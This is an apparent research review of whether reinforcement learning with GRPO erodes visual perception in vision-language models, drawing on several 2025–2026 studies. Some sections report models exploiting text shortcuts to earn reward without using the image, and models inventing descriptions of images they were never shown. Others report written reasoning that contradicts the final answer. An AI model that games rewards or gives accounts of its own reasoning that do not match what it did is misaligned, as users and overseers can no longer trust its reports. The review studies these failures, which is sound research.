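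A late penalty might work slowly because of how GRPO works. With λ = 1, a right and unchanged answer in the correct format earns exactly 0, and the model learns nothing from a group that contains only such answers. In groups of five, this happens 24% of the time if three quarters of the model's answers are right and unchanged, and 77% of the time if 95% of them are. Once a model has become consistent, the penalty can therefore affect training in fewer groups, whether or not the model relies on a shortcut.

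Xu also looked for matching changes inside the network. Activations in the middle layers differed most between penalty strengths, but these differences were no larger than the variation from resampling the data.

### Confidence with and without the video

In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) examined how certain a model is at each stage of training. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL with GRPO on 20,000 video questions and analysed checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter version. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a question and then the correct response one token at a time, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next token. They did this once with the video and once without it.

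The entropy of these probabilities is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If H_v is the average entropy with the video and H_0 the average without it, the entropy gap is

G = H_0 − H_v

A large gap G means that the video makes the model much more certain. During training, H_v fell, so the model became more confident, but G fell too. Liang and colleagues call this combination "perceptual uncertainty collapse" and conclude that the video accounts for less and less of the model's confidence. H_0 must have fallen by more than H_v, so the model also became more certain without a video, even though it always had one during training.

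The gap G can shrink even if the model uses the video as much as before. Suppose H_0 is 1.0 and H_v is 0.6, so G is 0.4. If training makes all predictions sharper and halves both entropies, they become 0.5 and 0.3, and G shrinks to 0.2. The video still removes 40% of the uncertainty. Dividing G by H_0 would distinguish this case from a real decline in the model's use of the video.

The gap also doesn't depend on which answer the model favors. For the picture of the boy's sum, a model might assign 99% probability to 114 without the picture and 99% to 110 with it. The two entropies would be the same and the gap would be zero, although the picture changed the answer. Liang and colleagues' remedy, a modified form of GRPO, compares the probabilities themselves, so it would detect the change.

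To find out why the gap shrinks, they analysed the direction of the training updates:

1. Take one token of the correct response and an update that makes it more likely when the model has the video. This update moves the parameters along A·∇log p, where A is the advantage and p the token's probability.
2. A small update changes any quantity by roughly the dot product of that quantity's gradient with the update. It therefore changes H_v by ηA·∇H_v·∇log p, where η is the learning rate.
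3. Reverse the sign and leave out η to get C_v = −A·∇H_v·∇log p. This number is positive when the update makes the model more certain with the video.
4. Keep the same update, but use the entropy without the video. This gives C_0 = −A·∇H_0·∇log p.
5. Subtract the two to get K = C_v − C_0, the part of the sharpening that is specific to the video.

K declined during training. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the updates increasingly sharpen the predictions the model already makes from the text.

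This result is closely tied to the entropy gap, G, because a single update of this kind changes G by ηC_v − ηC_0, or ηK, where K is the rate at which the gap would grow. If C_v is 0.05 and C_0 is 0.02, K is 0.03 and the gap widens. If they later become 0.04 and 0.035, K drops to 0.005 and the gap still widens, but more slowly. A falling K shows that updates erode the video's contribution only if K drops below zero.

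The analysis also follows the correct response, whereas GRPO trains on responses the model writes itself, many of them wrong. Liang and colleagues describe the analysis as a controlled probe of what an update would do, not a reconstruction of the actual training. In ordinary use, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 to 2.7 points higher after GRPO on all six video benchmarks they tried.

### Replacing the evidence

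Liang and colleagues have more direct evidence from a test with altered videos. They replaced the segments that show the answer with related but irrelevant clips from a video generator. They kept the question and its original options but added "None of the above", which is the correct answer because the altered video no longer supports the original one.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model gave the correct answer on the original videos, and how often it gave that same answer on altered videos that no longer contained the evidence for it. A model that ignored the video would give the answer equally often on both. The difference narrowed as training went on, so removing the evidence had less effect on the trained model.

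Part of this could be that training makes the model less likely to choose "None of the above", an option that appears only with the altered videos. If nearly all training questions have their correct answer among the ordinary options, reward will teach the model to pick one of those. Suppose the model detects that the evidence is missing in 60% of the altered videos and gives the old answer in the other 40%. When it detects missing evidence, it chooses "None of the above" 80% of the time before training but only 50% after, and otherwise gives the old answer. The share of old answers then rises from 52% to 70%, even though the model detects missing evidence just as often as before.

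One result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. When Liang and colleagues applied their remedy, the difference between original and altered videos widened, even though the training questions and the reward for correct answers stayed the same. So the questions alone don't force the model to avoid the new option. But the remedy may have made the model more likely to reject the listed answers without improving its perception.

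A simple control would be to offer "None of the above" with the original videos too, where it is wrong, and measure how often the model chooses it. Inserting a clip that makes one of the other listed answers correct would be better still. The test would then work like pair accuracy and need no special option.

### How far the three studies agree

| Study | Model | Length of training | Runs | What the tests track |
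|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 400 steps | 2 | Pair accuracy at reading named points |
| Xu | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 500 steps without a penalty, 150 with one | 2 without a penalty (one of only 80 steps), 1 for each penalty | Answers that survive shuffled frames |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion for the entropy analysis | One pass through 20,000 questions | 3 | Entropy with and without the video, and old answers on altered videos |

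Only Ye and colleagues show a model failing a perceptual test that it used to pass, even when it is given the image. The drop is about five points, on one narrow operation, in the smallest of these models. The video studies use larger models and find bigger or earlier changes, but their measures can change without any loss of perception.

The changes also happen at different times. Xu's rise was over by step 24, or about 12,000 questions if his batch size of 512 refers to questions, and all of Liang and colleagues' training used 20,000. Ye and colleagues' model had trained on more than 75,000 by step 150, and its pair accuracy was still slightly above the starting level. These may be separate effects. A model could start to give more uniform answers early and lose some of its ability to read images much later, or only one of these could happen. Running a paired test and a frame-removal test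 on the same video checkpoints would show whether the two occur together.

### Runs in which perception improved

Perception can also improve across successive checkpoints. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to play simple visual games and search for objects in a simulated home. Over 150 steps of GRPO, the model's success rate in a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes rose from 16% to 78%. The reward came mainly from succeeding at the task, but the model's accuracy also rose on separate questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. It rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points.

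The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict the number of holes from the network's internal activations. Over the model's training run, accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% for classifiers using the vision encoder's output, but rose from 81% to 92% for those using a middle layer of the language model. The language model apparently became better at extracting information the encoder already supplied, which matches the gains Ye and colleagues found with a frozen encoder.

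Attention, the weight that the network gives each token when it processes the others, shifted slightly towards the image. An image token received 0.340 times the average weight before training and 0.358 times afterwards. To test whether such a shift matters, Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on image tokens in the later layers of the model from before this training. Its accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, and its accuracy in the other environments rose by between 1 and 3 points. Increasing the weight on text tokens instead lowered its hole-counting accuracy to 23.3%.

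These games differ from geometry problems because the written instructions don't tell the player where the holes are, so a policy that ignores the picture will rarely win. In the two-strategy model, looking succeeds far more often than guessing, and rewarding the outcome should therefore strengthen looking.

*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a longer run with a larger model, in which perception also improved. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained with RLVR for 600 iterations and tested every 100. Its scores for recognising objects, reading text and locating things in images rose quickly for the first 200 iterations, then more slowly until the end. Each iteration used 512 questions, as in Ye and colleagues' long runs, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain the decline in those runs. However, the STEP3 developers kept the encoder frozen, filtered out questions whose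 images added little, and rewarded the model directly for pointing to the right place. Any of these choices could have protected its perception, and the benchmarks they tracked are less strict than pair accuracy.

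## Released models tested before and after training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the models themselves, often using small models and narrow data. They can also download models that other groups have trained with reinforcement learning and give each one the same tests as the model it started from. These models are closer to what people use, but the comparison is less controlled because a released model usually differs from its starting point in several ways, including training data, answer format and often an extra stage of supervised fine-tuning.

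### Losses that depend on the test

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL with the original models on six benchmarks. These covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as reading text in images and judging how attractive a photograph is. The reasoning versions generally did worse on perception and on distorted images. On VisOnlyQA, which tests whether a model can read geometric information from a picture, they scored consistently lower than the originals at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

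MiMo-VL-7B-RL was the exception, scoring about as well as MiMo-VL-7B-SFT. Phan and colleagues suspect this is because its developers rewarded many kinds of task besides mathematics. This is also the cleanest comparison in the study, because the developers released the versions from just before and after reinforcement learning. With the other models, some of the loss may have come from supervised fine-tuning.

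To see what reasoning rewards do on their own, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for 500 steps of GRPO on questions about mathematics, charts and photographs, without a KL penalty. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking a described object) | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| MMBench (general questions about images) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
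| AI2D (science diagrams) | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 26.3 | 40.7 |

The model's score on LISA fell by 7.5 points, which is nearly 12% of its starting score rather than the 7% that Phan and colleagues report. They describe the fall as a loss on perception, but the same model improved on diagrams and everyday photographs, which also require perception. The result is better described as a decline in marking objects.

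The LISA score is the average overlap between the marked region and the correct one. It could fall by this much if every region became a little less exact, or if the model picked the wrong object on about 12% more of the questions. More than half of the loss, 4.1 points, came in the first 100 steps, when the model had seen only about 1,600 questions. This fast drop could mean that training changed how the model answers before it changed what the model can perceive. Training rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning, which may not help with marking objects. When Phan and colleagues rewarded written reasoning on a marking task too, the model shortened its reasoning from several hundred characters to a few dozen. Their method, RECAP, prevented the loss on LISA by mixing perceptual tasks into the training.

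Answer format can seriously distort comparisons of this kind. In the same set of results, the released model Vision-R1 scored exactly 0 on AI2D. AI2D is multiple choice, so random guessing would score well above zero. The scoring program evidently couldn't parse the model's answers. The original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.2 on ScienceQA, another multiple-choice test, and about 65 after training on a mixture of tasks. Some of the gains in the table may also be due to answers that the program could parse more easily.

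Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five released models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Averaging their results on five sets of spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer, gives the first column below. VStar asks about small details in photographs, and the last column is the share of boxes that overlap the correct one by at least half on RefCOCOg, a test of locating described objects:

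| Model | Spatial questions | VStar | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 72.4 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 72.3 | 63.4 | 86.1 |
| SpaceR | 71.6 | 59.2 | 75.6 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 71.3 | 77.0 | not reported |
| Vision-R1 | 69.2 | 80.6 | 62.4 |
| Video-R1 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

None of the tuned models beats the original on the spatial average, although several were trained specifically for spatial reasoning. The larger losses are on the other two tests, and they differ by model. VLAA-Thinker locates objects as well as the original but loses 15 points on VStar. Vision-R1 gains slightly on VStar but loses 24 points on locating objects. It also does much worse on LISA, scoring 47.3 compared with 65.1 for the original and 63.1 for VLAA-Thinker.

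The VStar percentages are consistent with a test of 191 questions. With that many questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of at most about 5 points, so chance can explain the small changes for Vision-R1 and ViGoRL-Spatial but not the losses of 15 to 24 points for the other three. Training SpaceR and Video-R1 largely on video may have hurt them on this test of small details, because video frames tend to be less detailed than photographs.

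Written reasoning also affects these scores. When Zhao and colleagues inserted a short, empty piece of reasoning so that the models answered at once, ViGoRL-Spatial's spatial average rose from 71.3 to 73.5, above the original model's. At least part of ViGoRL-Spatial's apparent loss of perception therefore came from how it answered. Video-R1, however, lost another 6 points on VStar when it answered at once.

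### A medical model with the wrong images

Zafar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL: the original, one trained with RLVR on 23,000 medical questions without images, and one trained with RLVR on questions with images. They gave each model 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, asking each question with the real image, a grey one and a swapped one.

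After RLVR with images, accuracy rose from 56.5% (226 of 400 questions) to 58.8% (235), and image sensitivity, the share of answers that changed with the image, fell from 48.2% (193) to 39.8% (159). The standard error of a share p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), about 2.5 percentage points here. If the two models' results were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

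The accuracy gain of 2.25 points is well within that. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but not enough here to distinguish the gain from chance. Accuracy changed by −2, +7, −5 and +9 questions on the four benchmarks, so at least 23 questions must have switched between right and wrong. Even with only 23 switches, the gain would be less than two standard errors.

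The fall in image sensitivity is better supported. Sensitivity fell by 8.5 points (95% interval 1.6 to 15.4), or about 2.4 standard errors, and it fell on all four benchmarks. So the study gives reasonable evidence that the trained model changes its answers less often, but little evidence that it became more accurate.

The gain also depends on PMC-VQA, which supplied the training questions. On the other three benchmarks, the number of correct answers rose only from 176 to 178 out of 300, while the number that changed with the image fell from 130 to 104.

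**Learning to guess on PMC-VQA.** The clearest sign of a text shortcut also comes from PMC-VQA:

| PMC-VQA, 100 questions | Real image | Grey image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 29 | 25 |
| RLVR without images | 44 | 30 | 25 |
| RLVR with images | 57 | 48 | 44 |

These questions have four options, so the original model did little better than chance without the right image. After training on PMC-VQA, it answered almost half of the questions correctly when shown a grey rectangle instead of the image. This 19-point rise is nearly three standard errors and larger than the rise with real images. The training questions apparently contain patterns that also help on the test questions, and the model learned to use them because it was rewarded for correct answers. This is close to what the two-strategy argument predicts when guessing becomes reliable enough to be worthwhile.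 Accuracy with the real image also rose, so the result doesn't show that the model perceives worse.

The model trained without images changed its answers on 200 of the 400 questions, about as often as the original did. So RLVR by itself did not make these models less sensitive to the image. Sensitivity fell with training on image questions that could be partly answered from the text.

On PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, the model trained without images got 56 questions right with the correct images and 65 with wrong ones. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that relevant images disrupted its text-based answers, but the sample can't support that conclusion, because their 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.21 to 0.05 and includes zero. The intervals for the other two models also include zero, at −0.12 to 0.13 for the original and −0.07 to 0.16 for the one trained with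 images. Both are wide enough to include a benefit of more than 10 percentage points from the correct images. Since the original model already shows no measurable benefit, reinforcement learning can't have caused the lack of one.

They also stress that the model trained without images kept 81% of its accuracy on VQA-RAD when grey images replaced the real ones. The original model also kept 81%, with 44 correct answers on grey images and 54 on real ones. The model trained with images kept 70%.

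**Two measures that disagree.** On VQA-RAD, as described earlier, swapping the image changed fewer answers after RLVR with images but cost more correct ones. This is possible because image sensitivity counts every changed answer, while the accuracy gap adds one when a right answer becomes wrong, subtracts one when a wrong answer becomes right, and ignores a change from one wrong answer to another. This gives

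changed answers − accuracy gap = 2 × (wrong to right) + (wrong to another wrong)

On VQA-RAD, this difference fell from 34 (43 − 9) to 12 (29 − 17). The trained model therefore made far fewer changes that don't reflect useful reading of the image, and this reduction outweighed its greater dependence on the correct image.

The published averages allow a full breakdown for all 400 questions:

| Effect of swapping the image | Original | RLVR with images |
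|---|---|---|
| Right answer became wrong | 107 | 93 |
| Wrong answer became right | 56 | 53 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong one | 30 | 13 |
| Answer did not change | 207 | 241 |

Of the 34 changes that disappeared, 17 were switches between wrong answers. In another 14, the kind that would matter for grounding, the model had needed the correct image to answer correctly. That drop of 14 is only about one standard error.

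Zafar and colleagues also measured how often a model describes something in the image but gives the same answer when the image is swapped. This rate, which they call hallucinated visual reasoning, rose from 38% to 43%. Most of the rise follows from the fall in image sensitivity. The share of unchanged answers rose from 54.5% to 60.9% among responses with a visual description and from 51.8% to 60.3% among all responses. These figures are so similar that a visual description is little indication of whether the answer depended on the image. Calling these cases hallucinations is too strong, because two different scans can both show a normal liver.

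### Misleading captions and false reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested reliance on text by adding a false statement and leaving the image unchanged. If a picture shows two chairs and the question asks how many there are, they might add the caption "This is an image with five chairs." In another version, they put a similar false statement at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

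All five tuned models lost a lot of accuracy when given a false caption. The caption "This is an image" made almost no difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the loss. A correct caption raised accuracy substantially. Adding "But I could be wrong" made both the loss and the gain smaller.

They also checked whether the models were unsure but had to pick an answer. When given the option "I'm not sure", the models chose it on 0.3% to 10% of questions with false captions, and their average accuracy fell slightly further.

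In these failures, the models could still work out the right answer from the image, but they gave more weight to the text. When the researchers started the reasoning of Vision-R1 or VLAA-Thinker with a false statement, the probability of the correct option dropped close to zero. Adding the words "but I think" restored much of it.

Released models can't easily show whether reinforcement learning created this weakness. InternVL3-8B, an untuned model from another family, also lost accuracy with false captions. Object location allows a direct comparison with the starting models. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence that put an object on the wrong side of the picture, and measured how much the boxes' overlap with the correct ones fell:

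| Model | Loss of overlap | Boxes that moved the suggested way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 6% | 34% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 31% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 32% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 57% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 70% |
| InternVL3-8B, original | 20% | 56% |
| SenseNova-SI, built on InternVL3-8B | 2% | 26% |

SpaceR and Video-R1 became much easier to mislead than the model they started from, while VLAA-Thinker became neither easier nor harder to mislead. SenseNova-SI, which its developers tuned for spatial reasoning, became much harder to mislead than its starting model.

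The last column counts movements of any size, so if a model's boxes shifted slightly at random whenever the prompt changed, about half would move the suggested way. Only Video-R1's 70% is far above that. In one example, after a caption mentioned an object on the right, Video-R1 drew a box around much of the right half of the picture, although the girl it was asked to locate was on the left.

### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

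A model's answer can also contradict the conclusion of its reasoning. In one test, Zhao and colleagues started SpaceR's reasoning with the false statement that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. The model's reasoning concluded that the apples were at the top, but the model then correctly answered "bottom right".

They call reasoning faithful if its conclusion matches the final answer. This is a narrower meaning than usual, since reasoning can match the answer without having produced it. They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check for a match. On 600 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 91.8% of the time. It was stricter than the humans, accepting 65.3% of responses where they accepted 70.8%.

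The models that best resisted false reasoning were also the least faithful by this measure. That makes sense, because a model that always answers in line with its reasoning will be wrong whenever it accepts a false start to that reasoning. SpaceR's answer about the apples probably came from the image, even though its written reasoning did not. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a different problem from weak perceptual grounding.

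SpaceR's confidence fits this account. Zhao and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave the correct option on ordinary questions, then measured how well that probability predicted which answers the model would keep after a false start. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, SpaceR scored 0.945, Vision-R1 0.637 and VLAA-Thinker 0.611. SpaceR almost always kept the right answer if it had been confident in it beforehand.

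SpaceR did not show this resistance when locating objects. Starting its reasoning with a false hint cut its boxes' overlap with the correct ones by 80%, the largest drop of any model. Only 45% of the boxes moved in the suggested direction, so the model seems to have lost track of the object more often than it followed the hint.

To test whether reinforcement learning causes the mismatch between reasoning and answer, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO. They used about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and added Geometry3K in some runs. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the right format, and 0.1 for the format alone. Benchmark accuracy rose over training, but faithfulness generally declined, even on questions with no misleading text. The reward covers only the answer and the format, so it does not penalize reasoning that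 points to a different answer.

In a further training run, they added a caption or the start of a line of reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were true and half were false. The resulting model did nearly as well with false captions as without them. It improved less with false reasoning, perhaps because models are more likely to continue their own text than to follow a caption. Faithfulness still declined during this run.

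They then gave the full reward only if the answer was correct and matched the reasoning. This kept the answer and reasoning consistent, but when they combined it with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned to follow the true hints instead of checking them against the image. This is probably because the model was now rewarded on a question with a false start only if it openly corrected itself. If it rarely did so, most groups of answers to such questions would earn no reward and so provide no training signal, while following a true hint was rewarded every time.

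Zhao and colleagues warn that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between sets of training data. This warning also applies to the released models, since each usually comes from a single training run.

### Frontier models without an earlier version

The same paper also tested four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They lost less accuracy to misleading text than the open models, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from current open-source training methods and is not inherent in the tasks.

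Part of the gap between open and closed models comes from how they were tested. The researchers could insert false reasoning directly into open models, but with closed models they could only ask for it in the prompt, which leaves a model freer to abandon that reasoning. They also left out empty responses and refusals. Closed models may differ in size, pretraining and data as well as in reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helps.

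Gemini 2.5 Pro can perceive an image correctly and still not rely on it when answering. Given a picture of four bananas and a caption saying there were none, it counted four in its reasoning but gave the caption's answer. In another case, given a photograph of a cat beside its reflection and a caption mentioning two cats, it recognised the reflection and correctly answered one.

Asadi and colleagues went further and removed the images entirely, yet frontier models kept most of their benchmark accuracy. In their reasoning, the models often described an image that would justify their chosen answer, and these descriptions looked no different from ones written with a real image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. The researchers think the models had learned the benchmarks' patterns, and some of the test questions, from public data during pretraining.

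Answers like these may have more than one cause. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examined the internal activations of two open models and found them consistent with two kinds of behaviour. In one, the model responds as if it had been given an image when it hadn't. In the other, it answers from patterns in the text without using its visual representations. Removing text clues from the training questions might reduce the second kind but probably not the first.

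Testing only the finished model can't show whether reinforcement learning caused either behaviour. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without, so that it keeps 75% of its accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, it might have scored 75% and 45%, keeping 60%, or 70% and 60%, keeping 86%. Training would have increased the share of accuracy it keeps without images in the first case and reduced it in the second. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that some newer commercial models invented visual details more often than older ones, but successive versions may also differ in pretraining, data and size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

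Sorting a finished model's mistakes by type has the same limit. Even if most are perceptual, that share also depends on how many other errors the model makes. Suppose a model makes 10 perceptual errors and 10 others before reinforcement learning, and 8 and 2 afterwards. Perceptual errors rise from 50% to 80% of the total, even though the model's perception has improved. The choice of questions would also affect the share, because a test built from past failures would contain many questions of the kinds models still find hard.

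Measuring what reinforcement learning contributed requires running the same tests on the versions saved immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts and limits on reasoning. Outside researchers can do this with MiMo-VL, but OpenAI and Google don't release the earlier versions of their models.

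## Separating reinforcement learning from supervised training and longer answers

Many released models received extra supervised fine-tuning and write long explanations where the original model answered briefly. Either difference could lower their scores on perceptual tests even if reinforcement learning did no harm. To find the cause, researchers have to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning directly and vary answer length separately.

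### Perception that improves more slowly

Wu and colleagues, who scored transcription and reasoning separately, trained two 2-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on Sudoku and graph colouring. In graph colouring, the model must give connected points different colours while using as few colours as possible. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 worked solutions per task, then applied reinforcement learning with up to 16,000 further puzzles.

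Both models started with almost no ability to transcribe or solve the puzzles. On Sudoku, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's reasoning score by 43.6 points and its perception score by 9.8. InternVL gained 44.8 points in reasoning and 0.2 in perception. Reinforcement learning started from versions whose two scores were about equal, and it again improved reasoning more for both models on both puzzles. Perception therefore improved less than reasoning but was not lost. The experiment could hardly have shown a loss, because the models had so little perception of these puzzles before training.

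In supervised fine-tuning, the lag seems to come from the number of tokens. The transcription makes up only 2.2% of the tokens in a graph-colouring solution and 2.5% in a Sudoku solution, and the training loss averages over all tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the transcription its own weight λ:

loss = λ × (average loss on transcription tokens) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on reasoning tokens)

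With the best λ, the models solved 10.0 to 13.8 percentage points more puzzles from the images. Setting the weight automatically from the size of each part's gradient raised the gain to as much as 18.2 points. Very high values of λ improved transcription further but hindered reasoning.

The same remedy failed in reinforcement learning. These are Qwen's results on graph colouring, in percent:

| Weight on transcription | Puzzles solved | Exact transcriptions | Reasoning score |
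|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (about 0.02) | 18.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| 0.2 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 18.8 |

A supervised example always contains the correct transcription, so giving the transcription more weight helps. In GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so some tokens are wrongly rewarded or penalized, and more weight also amplifies those errors. The weight increases were also large, and smaller ones might have done less damage. If the transcription is 2.2% of the answer, a weight of 0.1 makes its updates about 4.5 times as strong, and a weight of 0.5 about 23 times.

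In the last row of the table, the model solved 13.2% of the puzzles but transcribed only 2.2% exactly, so most of its correct solutions must have followed an inexact transcription. This is possible because missing a line between two points doesn't make the answer wrong if the model colours those points differently anyway. The reward for this puzzle therefore doesn't require exact perception.

### When the reward follows reasoning more closely

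Wu and colleagues attribute the lag in reinforcement learning to "reward coupling", meaning that the reward depends more closely on reasoning than on perception. Across 2,500 sampled responses for each model and puzzle, the reward's correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 with exact transcription and from 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning.

A simple example gives similar numbers. Suppose a model transcribes correctly with probability p and reasons correctly with probability q, independently, and needs both to earn the reward. The correlations are then

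reward and perception: √(q(1 − p) / (1 − pq))

reward and reasoning: √(p(1 − q) / (1 − pq))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, they are 0.33 and 0.67. Out of 100 responses, 50 contain an accurate transcription, but only 10 of those earn the reward. The other 40 score the same as responses with an inaccurate transcription.

The formulas are symmetrical, so in this example the reward correlates more strongly with whichever skill fails more often. If reasoning improves until q = 0.8, the reward's correlation with perception rises to 0.82 and its correlation with reasoning falls to 0.41. Perception might therefore catch up once a model reasons reliably.

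The measured correlations probably exaggerate the difference. Wu and colleagues counted reasoning as correct if it solved the puzzle as the model had transcribed it. A misread digit usually leaves a Sudoku with no solution, so reasoning can succeed only after an accurate transcription. Correct reasoning then always earns the reward, and its correlation with reward is 1.00 even if the model fails at both skills equally often. With p = q = 0.5, for example, the correlation between perception and reward would be only 0.58.

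Changing the reward is a better test. Wu and colleagues replaced part of the reward for solving the puzzle with a reward for exact transcription, and tried four different proportions. The last column gives the best result:

| Puzzle and model | Before RL | Standard reward | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, Qwen | 10.2 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| Graph colouring, InternVL | 15.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
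| Sudoku, Qwen | 18.4 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| Sudoku, InternVL | 14.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The perception reward helped in three of the four cases, by up to 6.0 points. Some of this may be luck, because the column shows the best of four runs and each test had 500 puzzles. When the researchers repeated one Sudoku setting five times, the average was 54.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If those were Qwen runs, which seems likely from the score, the typical gain is nearer 4 points than 6.

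On graph colouring, the perception reward raised Qwen's rate of exact transcription from 22.6% to 25.4%, a difference of about one standard error. The full set of reward mixtures provides stronger evidence for reward coupling, because mixtures that correlated more with perception generally produced larger perceptual gains.

Wu and colleagues also tried substitutes for the exact transcription, since some images have none. Comparing the model's transcription with one from Gemini 3 Flash worked almost as well as comparing it with the true one, and Qwen solved 21.0% of the graph-colouring puzzles with this substitute. CLIP similarity, a common measure of how well a text matches an image, had almost no correlation with exact transcription. On ordinary benchmarks, rewarding Qwen based on a larger model's judgement of its description raised its score by 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro,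 and left its HallusionBench score unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning that improves diagram reading

Reinforcement learning seems to improve perception in geometry. For *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Chung, Joshi and colleagues built a test from 926 problems in which every fact in the diagram is known. They turned each fact into a two-option question, such as which of two angles is marked as 50 degrees. Every model trained with reinforcement learning answered more of these questions correctly than the model it was built on. The only models that got worse were those fine-tuned on worked solutions with images and not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

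Four of the model families, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, include one version from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The table shows their average scores over ten kinds of fact, weighted equally. The original model scores 63.6, and random guessing would score 50.

| Model | Supervised examples | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | With images | 58.8 | 64.2 |
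| Vision-R1 | With images | 61.6 | 68.0 |
| Revisual-R1 | Text only | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| OVR | Text only | 73.3 | 76.3 |

All four averages rose during reinforcement learning. Of the 40 scores behind them, 33 rose, 5 fell and 2 stayed the same. The final R1-OneVision is barely better than the original Qwen model and does worse on five of the ten kinds of fact. Reinforcement learning reversed most of a loss from supervised fine-tuning, but someone who compared only the original and final models might blame it for the lower scores.

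Chung and colleagues also gave the models each problem with the diagram replaced by a complete text description. During reinforcement learning, Revisual-R1 improved by 6.6 points with diagrams and by only 1.5 with descriptions, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. A possible reason, based on the formulas above, is that Revisual-R1 could already solve 62% of the problems from text, so its failures with diagrams were more likely to be failures of perception. Vision-R1 could solve only 35% from text, and it gained 13.4 points with descriptions and 9.2 with diagrams. R1-OneVision doesn't fit this explanation, since it also reasoned poorly but improved only with diagrams.

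A model's scores on these questions can improve without its vision improving, because it can sometimes work out which of two options is more plausible. In one published response, a model decides which three points lie on a line partly by considering what is typical in geometry problems.

The models also gave more consistent answers across versions of a diagram that the researchers had redrawn without changing the correct answer, such as by rotating it or adding lines. Vision-R1's consistency rose from 21.1% to 39.4% during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on newly drawn diagrams also rose, from 26.8% to 36.0%, which matters because a model that ignored diagrams would be perfectly consistent too.

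### Which kind of training forgets more

Training on one task can also damage abilities that the task doesn't use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested this with jigsaw puzzles. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the original order, which it could not do at all beforehand. They then tested it on older tasks, including locating described objects (RefCOCO) and answering questions about documents (DocVQA). These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

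| Training | Jigsaws solved | RefCOCO | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Supervised, answers only | 53 | 6.1 | 81.6 |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 70 | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| Supervised, correct responses from the RL run | 70 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

The model kept nearly all of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning. Most of its other scores fell slightly, but none by much more than two points. Supervised fine-tuning weakened those abilities far more, although it used far fewer steps.

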